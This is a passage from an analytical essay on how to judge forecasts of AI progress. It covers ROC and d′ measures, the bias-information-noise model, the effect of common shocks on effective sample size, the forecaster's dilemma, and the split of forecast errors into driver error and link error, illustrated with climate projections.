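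If the spread were 1.5 times as large for events that happen as for events that don't, the hit and false-alarm rates of groups F and S would lie on the same ROC curve, with an area of 0.82. The groups would be equally sensitive and differ only in their thresholds, and the gap in *d′* would come from wrongly assuming equal spreads. We can't rule this out with one pair of rates per group. With probability forecasts, each cut-off adds a point to the curve, so we can check whether it has the shape that equal spreads would produce. The area under a curve drawn from the full set of forecasts doesn't depend on that assumption, and Wixted considers it a more robust measure than *d′* for practical purposes.

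The forecaster also needs to use the same threshold for every question. Metaculus forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power, so a single threshold can't describe them well. Suppose a group has S's sensitivity on both benchmarks and spending, but gets 94% hits and 50% false alarms on benchmarks and 60% hits and 10% false alarms on spending. If the two categories have the same number of questions and the same outcome rate, pooling them gives 77% hits and 30% false alarms. The group's *d′* falls from 1.53 to 1.26, even though its forecasts are no worse.

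Pooling can also raise the measure. If 80% of the benchmark events happen and only 20% of the spending events do, the pooled rates are 87% and 18%, and *d′* rises to 2.04 because the group gets credit for expecting benchmarks to move faster than spending. That expectation may be real knowledge, but it is a single judgement that affects every answer. Calculating the area within each category and then averaging avoids both distortions.

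The most basic requirement is enough events that happened and enough that didn't. Wixted describes a memory test that shows people only faces they have seen before. Someone who says "yes" to all 25 could have an excellent memory or none at all, and he reports that researchers still mistakenly test only one kind of item. The XPT's four AI measures have the same flaw if the actual results count as events, because all four happened. With a 20% cut-off, the experts have three hits and the superforecasters one. With a 50% cut-off, neither group has any. No cut-off gives a false-alarm rate, so *d′* and the ROC area are undefined for these questions.

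A standard correction for rates of 0% or 100% adds half a case to the hits and the false alarms, and one case to each of the totals they are divided by. Here it would give both groups a false-alarm rate of 50% purely because of the correction, since neither group had an opportunity to make a false alarm.

A short list with a few events that didn't happen is only slightly better. If 16 of 20 events happen, the false-alarm rate depends on the other four. Changing a forecaster's answer on one of those four from "no" to "yes" could raise the rate from 25% to 50% and reduce *d′* by 0.67, more than the difference between F and S. A contest held in a period of fast progress therefore needs some questions about events ambitious enough that they probably won't happen even at that pace.

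### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can discriminate poorly because they know little or because they use what they know inconsistently. The area under the ROC curve can't distinguish between these causes. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a model that estimates the two separately, along with directional bias.

They explain it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. The variation in the second forecaster's forecasts is useful because it is correlated with the outcomes. The variance of these forecasts is 0.0625, and so is their covariance with the outcomes.

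Bias changes the average forecast. Someone who sees neither toss and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will give two heads a 36% chance.

Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the forecaster sees two tosses and believes both belong to the game, but only one does. They say 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, so there is no bias. The covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, because the forecaster has still seen only one relevant toss. But the variance of the forecasts is now 0.1875, and the extra 0.125 is noise.

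For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity, *Z\**, that adds up everything favouring or opposing the event, including things nobody knows yet. The event happens if *Z\** is above zero. *Z\** has a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean that matches the base rate, the frequency with which such events happen. A forecaster's reading of the evidence is another normally distributed quantity, *Z*. Three parameters relate the two:

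$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

$$\text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z) - \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

Bias can be positive or negative. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would allow perfect forecasts if there were no bias or noise. Noise has no upper limit. If γ is the information, the forecaster states a probability of

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

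This formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and an analyst couldn't distinguish a noisy forecaster who had made the correction from someone with less information and no noise. Satopää and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable when a proper score rewards accuracy, because people then have an incentive to remove the errors they know about. If a group forecasting AI suspected it was too optimistic and lowered its forecasts, the model would therefore measure only the optimism that remained.

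The three parts don't match the earlier decompositions exactly. Murphy's reliability term includes overconfidence, which this model treats as noise. Satopää and colleagues object to measuring bias and noise directly on probabilities, because the limits of 0% and 100% make the two depend on each other. If a forecaster's average forecast is close to 100%, for example, their forecasts can't vary much.

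The same problem affects the signed error. Under the model, noise pulls a group's average forecast toward 50%. If 80% of events happen, a group with no bias and a noise level of 1 will give an average forecast of about 72%, so it will seem to lean eight points toward slow progress. If 20% happen, the same group will average about 28% and seem to lean eight points toward fast progress. Some of a group's apparent pessimism when progress is fast can therefore be due to noise.

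### What made superforecasters better

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people made forecasts for the IARPA tournament between 2011 and 2015. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and about 19% of these changes happened. Their main results are for forecasts made 30 days before each question settled.

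The project had randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. It also selected the top 2% of forecasters each year as superforecasters, who worked together the next year.

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without and with training | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
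| Trained people working alone and in teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 |

Training individuals reduced noise but had little effect on bias or information. This was surprising because the tutorial was designed to correct biases such as neglect of base rates. Teamwork reduced both bias and noise and increased information. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers, and that team members made fewer erratic forecasts because others could see what they predicted.

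Superforecasters had nearly twice as much information as untrained individuals and about a quarter of the noise. Their average Brier score was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the untrained group. To estimate how much each of the model's three parameters contributed to this difference, Satopää and colleagues changed them one at a time and averaged the effects over all six possible orders, because the effect of each change depends on the others. Less noise lowered the untrained group's score by 23.5%, less bias by 15.0% and more information by 8.1%. These reductions account for about a half, a third and a sixth of the superforecasters' advantage, respectively.

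The evidence that superforecasters were less biased than untrained individuals is weaker than the evidence that they had more information and less noise. The model gave the first a probability of 90% and the other two nearly 100%. About ten days before questions settled, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they pushed their forecasts for unlikely changes too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suggest that some were trying to finish first. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly almost every time and worsens it a lot only rarely. Competition for a top place can therefore bias forecasts even under a proper scoring rule.

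Noise can also greatly reduce discrimination. If the untrained forecasters had known their own bias and noise and corrected for them perfectly, their forecasts would have been as good as noise-free forecasts with information of 0.08. For superforecasters, the figure is 0.41. The gap between the two groups is less than two to one in information, but about five to one after allowing for noise. So an AI specialist who knows more than a superforecaster could still discriminate less well if they turn their knowledge into probabilities less consistently.

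### Language models as forecasters

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Satopää and Tetlock, applied the bias, information and noise model to AI forecasting systems in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained copies of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy under a different proper scoring rule. They then tested the copies on 965 other questions.

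The copy trained on the Brier score and the one trained on the logarithmic score did almost equally well, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653, against 0.1861 for the original model. Most of the improvement in both came from less bias. The Brier-trained copy also gained more information (3.7% of the original score, against 1.3%), while the log-trained copy reduced noise more (2.6%, against 0.4%).

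The main comparison used one training run for each score, so Turtel and colleagues repeated these two conditions three times. The small difference in average Brier scores reversed, and the average ROC area was 0.7395 for both. In the bias, information and noise model, the Brier-trained copies still had higher estimates of both information and noise. Forecasters with equal ROC areas can therefore differ in both information and noise. Averaging several forecasts would help the noisier copy more, since averaging removes noise but can't add much information.

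### Applying the model to one period of AI progress

On oriented AI questions, the model's bias would directly estimate a group's lean, but the estimate depends on the base rate. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues point out in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that nobody can estimate a base rate without outcomes, so the model can't measure anyone's bias on questions about 2030 until those questions resolve. When all the outcomes come from one period, the base rate includes whatever made AI progress fast or slow in that period.

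Suppose that over many periods half of the "faster" events happen, so the average of *Z\** is zero. Group F's readings of the evidence average 0.4 and group S's average −0.4 in every period. In one period, a common shock, such as a new training method that improves nearly every system, adds 0.84 to *Z\** on every question, so 80% of the events happen. In another period, an equal shock in the opposite direction reduces the rate to 20%.

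| Outcomes used | F's bias | S's bias | F minus S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many periods | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fast period only | −0.44 | −1.24 | 0.80 |
| Slow period only | 1.24 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Over many periods, the two groups are equally biased in opposite directions. An analyst with data from only the fast period would conclude that both groups expected too little and that F was much less biased. An analyst with data from only the slow period would conclude that both expected too much and that the other group was much less biased. More questions from the same period would make either conclusion look more certain without making it more accurate. The difference between the groups is the same in every period, so data from one period can show how large it is, but not which group will be closer to the outcome in the next.

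With data from only one period, the model also can't distinguish foresight about the overall pace from a fixed expectation of fast progress. Suppose group F had seen the new training method coming and raised all its readings to an average of 0.84. Its bias in the fast period would be zero, as it would be for a group that always expects fast progress. Information is the covariance between readings and outcomes across questions, and a shock that adds the same amount to every question doesn't change it. F's foresight would count as information only in data from several periods, where its readings could rise before the fast ones and fall before the slow ones. Anyone who regards a correct lean as knowledge can fairly object that a single-period analysis doesn't measure it as such.

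A change of subject can have the same effect as a change of period. Under the model, the estimates for superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project imply an average forecast of about 21% for changes that happened about 20% of the time. A forecaster who learned there to expect few changes, and kept the same average forecast in a tournament where 80% of the changes happened, would be almost 60 percentage points too low on average. This is one possible reason the XPT's superforecasters expected less AI progress than the experts did, but the four measures can't confirm it.

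The Good Judgment Project was better suited to the model because its questions ranged from Arctic sea ice to bond yields. Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between forecasts on different questions. In simulations, mild or moderate dependence between questions did little harm. But they warn that events such as macroeconomic indicators may all reflect one underlying process, in which case an analyst would have to adapt the model. AI benchmarks are probably more like macroeconomic indicators than like the project's mix of questions.

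One possible adaptation is to include the shock in the uncertainty of the bias estimate. Suppose the pace of AI varies between periods with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the model's scale, so that a period one standard deviation faster than average would raise an outcome rate from 50% to 69%. Any estimate of bias from one period would then have a 95% range of at least plus or minus 1, however many questions it used. The largest bias Satopää and colleagues found in any group was 0.51, for untrained people working alone.

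## Why many questions settled in one period count as few

A contest with 30 questions offers far fewer than 30 chances to see who forecasts better if most of the answers are decided by a common shock, a cause that moves many outcomes in the same direction at once. OpenAI's o3 announcement was a small example. Besides the jump on FrontierMath described earlier, it raised the best known score on SWE-Bench Verified from 55.0% to 71.7%, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who had expected slow progress on both tests was wrong about both for the same reason.

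### One factor behind many scores

Larger training runs raise many scores together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 language models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component gave every test some weight and captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three components together captured about 97%. Among models built in the same way at different sizes, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power would therefore tend to raise a model's scores on most of the tests.

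Later studies also found a dominant common factor, though its size depends on the models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used benchmarks created since 2023, found a share of only about half. Its much smaller second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from most others. The Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but less good at vision and advanced mathematics.

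Epoch AI suggests two reasons why one component could dominate. There may be a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Either way, the scores would look much the same, and forecasters would face common shocks. A surge of investment would raise many scores, even if each improvement needed its own training data, and a collapse in funding would slow progress on all of them.

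These studies measure how scores vary between models, but an analyst judging forecasters needs to know whether a surprise on one question tends to come with a surprise in the same direction on another. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, because later models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. Forecasters in 2022 already knew that later models would do better, so the fact that they did was not a surprise.

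Looking at models from a shorter period removes some of the trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this for four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 and the first component captured 92% of the variance. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. This training may have raised scores on some benchmarks more than others and so weakened the common factor, but Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm this. With four models, the first component must capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores are unrelated.

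Nobody has measured the correlation between surprises directly, so the values of 0.3 and 0.6 used below are illustrations. The correlation is clearly below 1, because the AI Digest's respondents expected too little progress on Cybench and too much on SWE-Bench Verified in the same year.

### How many independent questions there are

Suppose an analyst averages some quantity over *n* questions, such as the difference between two groups' Brier scores. The quantity has a variance of σ² on each question and a correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of the average includes *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

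$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

An average over *m* independent questions would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 9.7 and the effective sample size is about 3.1. As more questions are added, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it can't exceed about 3.3.

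| Questions | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for the XPT's four AI measures, count as about 1.4 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a short list of results, makes 100 questions count as about nine.

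In the invented example of a fast world and a slow world, the correlation between events is 0.36. If the two worlds are equally likely, each event has a 50% chance overall. The chance that two given events both happen is the average of 0.8² and 0.2², or 0.34, compared with 0.25 if the events were independent. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by 0.25, the variance of a fair yes-or-no outcome, gives 0.36. However many questions there are, they can therefore never count as more than 1/0.36, or about 2.8, independent questions, because most of what we learn from them is which of the two worlds occurred.

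Turning scores into yes-or-no questions weakens the correlation between them. If two scores follow a normal distribution and each has an even chance of passing its threshold, a correlation of 0.45 between the scores becomes 0.3 between the outcomes. If surprises were as closely correlated as the scores in Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, the correlation between outcomes would be about 0.5, and a list of any length would count as no more than about two independent questions.

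Economists use the same formula for clustered data, such as pupils grouped by classroom. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that a cluster whose members are perfectly correlated counts as one observation, whatever its size.

### Why comparisons of leaning groups suffer most

How much the correlation matters depends on how the two groups' forecasts differ. If one group gives an event a probability of *p* and the other gives it *q*, the first group's lead in Brier score on that question is

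$$(q - y)^2 - (p - y)^2 = (p - q)(2y - p - q)$$

If group F forecasts 70% on every question and group S forecasts 30%, F's lead on each question is either +0.4 or −0.4. Only the outcome determines which, so the leads are exactly as correlated as the outcomes. If the outcomes of thirty questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, those questions give about as much evidence as three independent ones about which of these groups is better.

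An analyst who overlooks this correlation will often find a winner when there is none. Suppose half of the events happen over many periods, so F and S are equally good in the long run. The correlation makes the variance of F's average lead 9.7 times as large as the analyst thinks, and its standard error 3.1 times as large. Using a standard 5% test, the analyst declares a winner when the lead is more than 1.96 supposed standard errors from zero. That is only 0.63 true standard errors, so if the lead is normally distributed, the analyst will wrongly declare a winner 53% of the time.

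The normal curve is only an approximation here, and counting outcomes gives a higher figure. If 30 independent events each have an even chance, 21 or more will go the same way only about 4% of the time, so the analyst declares a winner whenever that happens. Suppose instead that the share of events that happen in a period is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The correlation between outcomes is then one-third, and the number of events that happen is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. Twenty of these 31 counts produce a winner, so the analyst finds one 65% of the time. Making shares near 50% slightly more likely lowers the correlation to 0.3 and the rate of false winners to about 62%.

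With 100 questions and the same correlation, the rate rises to about 77%, because the analyst becomes more confident while the evidence hardly improves. With 30 questions, even if all of the events happened, or none did, that would prove little, because it would occur in nearly 5% of periods.

This problem also occurs with real data. MacKinnon and colleagues describe experiments in which economists add a randomly generated, meaningless variable to a model of people's earnings and test whether it matters. A sound 5% test should find an effect about 5% of the time. The rate is far higher when the variable is the same for everyone in a state and the economists ignore the correlation between people in that state.

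### Why more forecasters do not help

Recruiting more people gives a better estimate of what a group believes, but everyone is still scored on the same outcomes. In the 30-question example, the common shock and the luck of individual questions together make F's lead vary between periods with a standard deviation of 0.227. Suppose that members' average Brier scores also vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten people in each group, the choice of people raises the standard deviation of F's lead to 0.232. With 1,000 people in each group, it would return to 0.227.

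A significance test that compares hundreds of people on the same few benchmarks treats the people as a sample and the outcomes as fixed. It can therefore show that people with short timelines really did score differently from people with long ones on those results, but not that the difference would recur in another year.

Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, found a similar problem in economics. In one of their examples, households choose how much to invest in a risky asset whose return depends partly on a shock that affects everyone. One year of data contains only one instance of that shock, however many households it covers, so it can't be used to estimate how much the shock varies. When the economists simulated a more complex economy and estimated it as though there were no common shocks, people appeared five to six times as averse to risk as they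 were in the simulation. They solved the problem by combining the household data with a long time series.

Collecting results from many periods can take a long time. Forecasts of American presidential elections cover 50 states, but a national swing moves many of them together, and there is only one election every four years. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) concludes that there isn't enough data to judge the forecasters by their results. Periods of AI progress are harder to count than elections because they don't have a fixed length.

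### Clustered standard errors and resampling by period

Analysts with data from many periods can allow for common shocks without estimating any correlations. Clustered standard errors do this by adding up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them. For *G* periods, with *D<sub>i</sub>* as one group's lead on question *i*, the formula for the average lead is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2$$

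If F does unusually well on most questions in a period, the deviations add up to a large sum, and the square of that sum increases the standard error. If the questions are independent, the deviations mostly cancel. The formula allows any pattern of correlation within a period but assumes that different periods are independent.

The formula fails when there is only one period. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the sum is zero however strong the common shock was. The factor in front of the sum also requires dividing by zero.

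Two periods are barely better than one. Suppose F leads by 0.24 in one and by 0.20 in the other, with equally many questions in each. The average lead is 0.22 and the clustered standard error is 0.02, so the lead is 11 standard errors from zero. That still falls short of the 12.7 standard errors that a 5% test requires with two periods. An analyst who used 1.96 instead would declare a winner 30% of the time when neither group had a true lead. The threshold falls to 4.3 with three periods and 2.8 with five. These thresholds are correct only if the periods' averages are roughly normal and equally variable. MacKinnon and colleagues say that there is no safe minimum number of clusters. Twenty can be enough in very favourable cases, and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones.

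Resampling by period avoids the formula. The analyst draws a set of whole periods at random, putting each one back before the next draw, recalculates the lead, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the lead is. With one period, every set is the same, so the lead appears to have no uncertainty. With two, F will be ahead in every set if it led in both periods. If F and S are equally good and each period is like a coin toss, one of them will lead in both periods half the time, and resampling will then make its advantage look certain.

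Grouping questions by subject, with one cluster for mathematics, another for coding and so on, would give more clusters but miss most of the dependence between questions. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clusters that are too narrow generally lead to far too many false positives, and that adding observations to the same clusters makes this worse.

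Dividing recent years into shorter periods has a similar weakness. Krakauer splits 2019 to 2025 into four periods according to how developers were improving their models. Even if an analyst had forecasts for all four periods, the forecasts might not be independent, since a surge of investment can last through several periods. A forecast made in 2022 about 2025 also spans more than one period, so it doesn't belong to a single cluster.

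### What one period can still show

Differences between questions within a period carry information that a common shock doesn't wipe out. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two groups' probabilities on question *i* and σ² is now the variance of each outcome, the variance of the average lead is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n^2}\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2 + \rho\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

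The common shock enters mainly through the last term, which depends on the sum of the differences. When one group gives higher probabilities on every question, the differences accumulate and this term dominates. When each group is higher by the same amount on half of the questions, the differences cancel and the term disappears. The shock then helps both groups equally, but on different questions.

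Here are three ways for two groups to differ by 40 percentage points on each of 30 questions, with outcomes that have an even chance overall and a correlation of 0.3:

| How the forecasts differ | Standard deviation of the average lead | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| One group is higher on every question | 0.227 | 3.1 |
| One group is higher on half, the other on the rest | 0.061 | 43 |
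| For comparison, independent outcomes | 0.073 | 30 |

In the middle row, the questions count as more than 30 independent ones because some of the variation in each outcome comes from the shock, which cancels out.

Discrimination is still hard to detect. Suppose group D gives 65% to half of the questions and 35% to the others, and over many periods the events happen at those rates. On average, D beats a constant forecast of 50% by 0.0225. With 30 questions, the standard deviation of that lead is about 0.022, so a group with real discrimination could easily finish behind. D would need about 110 questions for its expected lead to be twice the standard deviation. D can reach that number by answering more questions in the same period, whereas F and S would need more periods.

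The shock cancels out exactly only if it affects every question equally. MacKinnon and colleagues make the same point about subtracting each cluster's average, a common way to remove shared effects. If a good teacher helps some pupils more than others, subtracting the class average leaves those differences in the data. The o3 announcement also affected benchmarks unequally, since it left the best known scores on Cybench and OSWorld unchanged.

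Shocks can also differ by subject, which matters when a group's whole advantage comes from one judgement, that benchmarks will outpace spending. Suppose that 15 of the 30 questions are about benchmarks and 15 about spending, with a separate shock for each subject. Outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 within a subject and none between subjects. If one group's forecasts are 40 points higher than the other's on every benchmark question and 40 points lower on every spending question, the differences add up to zero across all 30 questions but not within either subject. The standard deviation of the lead is then 0.167, and the 30 questions count as about six.

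If each group instead gives the higher forecast on about half of the questions within each subject, both shocks nearly cancel and the 30 questions again count as about 43. Common shocks therefore also have little effect on discrimination when it is measured within subjects, as with the ROC area.

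## Judging forecasts in the light of the world that occurred

When one shock moves most of the outcomes, analysts naturally take the world that occurred as given and ask who understood it best. They do this in at least three ways. They may score only the striking events that happened. They may replace a forecaster's wrong assumptions about computing power or investment with the actual figures and recalculate the forecast. Or they may ask forecasters in advance what will happen under various conditions, and later score only the answers whose conditions came true. People call all three "conditioning on what happened", but scoring only the striking events rewards directional bias, while the other two methods can help to separate bias from knowledge.

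### Scoring only the striking events

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses two cases to show the danger of judging forecasts only after an extreme event. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press paid great attention to the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public, though they were cleared on appeal. Judging forecasts this way makes anyone who predicts disaster every time look good and skilful forecasters look foolish.

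They demonstrate this with simulated outcomes that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance comes from something a well-informed forecaster can see beforehand, and the rest is unpredictable. The ideal forecaster predicts exactly the part that can be seen. The "extremist" sees the same thing but adds 2.5 to every forecast, so it discriminates as well as the ideal forecaster but leans enormously upward. A third forecaster always predicts the average. The table gives the three forecasters' mean squared errors.

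| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, and most of them were that high partly because of luck. The ideal forecaster's predictions for them average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's average about 3.2, which is 1.1 too high and therefore closer. An analyst who measured signed errors on these cases alone would conclude that the ideal forecaster leans heavily toward low outcomes.

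Using a proper score doesn't help when forecasts are judged only on the highest outcomes. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the ideal forecaster scores 1.22 over all outcomes and the extremist scores 5.90, but on the highest 5% of outcomes the extremist does better, with 1.88 against 2.30. As Lerch and colleagues explain, a proper score stops being proper once the analyst multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome.

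With yes-or-no questions, it is easy to work out how far this would distort an honest forecast. If the analyst counts each event that happens *k* times as heavily as each one that doesn't, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* gets the best expected Brier score by stating *q*, where

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If an analyst gives events that happened *k* times as much weight as events that didn't, a forecaster scores best by multiplying their odds by *k*. If *k* is 3.4, someone who believes 20% scores best by saying 46%, and as *k* grows, the best answer approaches 100%. Multiplying the odds by 3.4 also brought the XPT superforecasters' probabilities close to the experts', so an analyst who used that weight would be rewarding a lean toward saying events will happen.

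An analyst who cares most about extreme outcomes can choose a range of extreme values in advance and, whatever the outcome, score the probability each forecaster gave to exceeding each value in the range. Lerch and colleagues tried this with a range covering the highest 5% of outcomes. On this score, where lower is better, the ideal forecaster got 0.018, the one who always predicts the average got 0.019, and the extremist got 0.575. This ranks the three correctly, although the ideal forecaster's lead is tiny. In further simulations, such weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecaster was better. Lerch and colleagues also found that the dilemma disappears when outcomes are mostly predictable, because the ideal forecaster then predicts the extremes too.

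For AI, the equivalent mistake is to start from a famous surprise, such as Minerva's score on MATH in 2022, and ask who expected it. Steinhardt chose his four benchmarks before anyone knew the results, and progress on one of them, Adversarial CIFAR-10, was slower than forecast. A commentator who remembers only MATH and MMLU leaves out the one result that counted against expecting fast progress everywhere. Someone who cites the XPT's AI questions as proof that experts forecast better in general, but omits its questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, makes a similar mistake.

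### People who called an extreme outcome

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model and checked it against two laboratory experiments and the forecasts that professional economists gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall.

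The reason, according to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme outcomes are rare and people who overreact to signals are more likely to predict them. Suppose we add a fourth forecaster to the simulation above, who sees the predictable part of each outcome but triples it. When an outcome is in the highest 5%, this forecaster has predicted a value that high about 61% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the ideal forecaster. But more than four in five of the fourth forecaster's predictions of values that high are wrong, and the mean squared error over all outcomes is 2.0, three times the ideal forecaster's and twice that of someone who always predicts the average.

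This forecaster has no directional bias, because tripling exaggerates low forecasts as much as high ones. The overreactor and the extremist both do well when outcomes are high, so the analyst needs the other outcomes to tell them from each other and from a skilled forecaster.

The economists' forecasts covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, so the field evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on AI. In three years, a few common shocks could have determined which economists correctly predicted extreme outcomes. The formal argument doesn't depend on those years, but it does require that extreme outcomes be hard to predict.

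In the Harvard Business Review interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that an entrepreneur's big success is probably one hit among many failures. He adds that a lucky year gives a firm an advantage in the next one. Similarly, a forecaster who correctly predicted one AI breakthrough may gain readers and influence that depend little on later accuracy. It is better to check what else the forecaster expected by the same date and how much of it happened.

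### Replacing a wrong assumption with the actual figure

An upstream driver is a quantity that helps determine AI progress and must itself be forecast, such as investment or training compute (the computing power used to train a system). A forecast of a benchmark score can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged a driver or misjudged its effect. If forecasters state their assumptions, an analyst can tell these mistakes apart.

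Suppose forecaster A expects compute to grow tenfold and each tenfold increase to add 20 points to a benchmark score. Forecaster B expects compute to grow a hundredfold, which is two tenfold increases, and expects each of those to add 10 points. Both forecast a rise of 20 points. Compute then grows a hundredfold and the benchmark score rises by 40 points. Both forecasts are 20 points too low, so A and B get the same result on every ordinary accuracy score.

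To separate their mistakes, let *d* be the number of tenfold increases in compute and *s* the points that each one adds, with hats for what the forecaster expected. The signed error splits into two parts:

$$\hat{s}\hat{d} - sd = \underbrace{\hat{s}(\hat{d} - d)}_{\text{driver error}} + \underbrace{(\hat{s} - s)\,d}_{\text{link error}}$$

| Forecaster | Growth expected | Points per tenfold | Forecast | Forecast using actual compute | Driver error | Link error |
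|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 times | 20 | +20 | +40 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 100 times | 10 | +20 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| C | 10,000 times | 10 | +40 | +20 | +20 | −20 |

A understood how compute affects scores but did not foresee the growth in compute. B foresaw the growth but underestimated its effect. C's forecast was exactly right, but only because two mistakes cancelled. If compute later grows by another factor of ten and again adds 20 points, A's rule will work well for anyone who knows about the growth in advance. B is the better guide to how much compute companies will buy.

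When a forecaster gets both the driver and the link wrong, the share of the error assigned to each depends on which is corrected first. Someone who expected tenfold growth in compute and 10 points per tenfold would have been 30 points too low. Correcting compute first gives a driver error of −10 and a link error of −20, while correcting the link first gives a driver error of −20 and a link error of −10. The analyst can average the two orders, as Satopää and colleagues did when they divided the superforecasters' advantage among bias, information and noise.

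### Climate projections after correcting for emissions

Climate scientists have used this method on a much longer record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2001. Each combined a climate model with an assumption about forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Human forcing depends largely on emissions, which climate scientists can't be expected to predict.

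Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the warming that occurred. Of the other seven, four had projected too much warming and three too little. When the projections were compared with observations on warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

The best-known case is a set of projections published by James Hansen and colleagues in 1988. The middle projection, Scenario B, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But its assumed forcing grew 27% faster than the actual forcing, so its warming per unit of forcing was only about 21% too high, which was within the range of uncertainty. Correcting for the difference in forcing raised its skill score from 0.48 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

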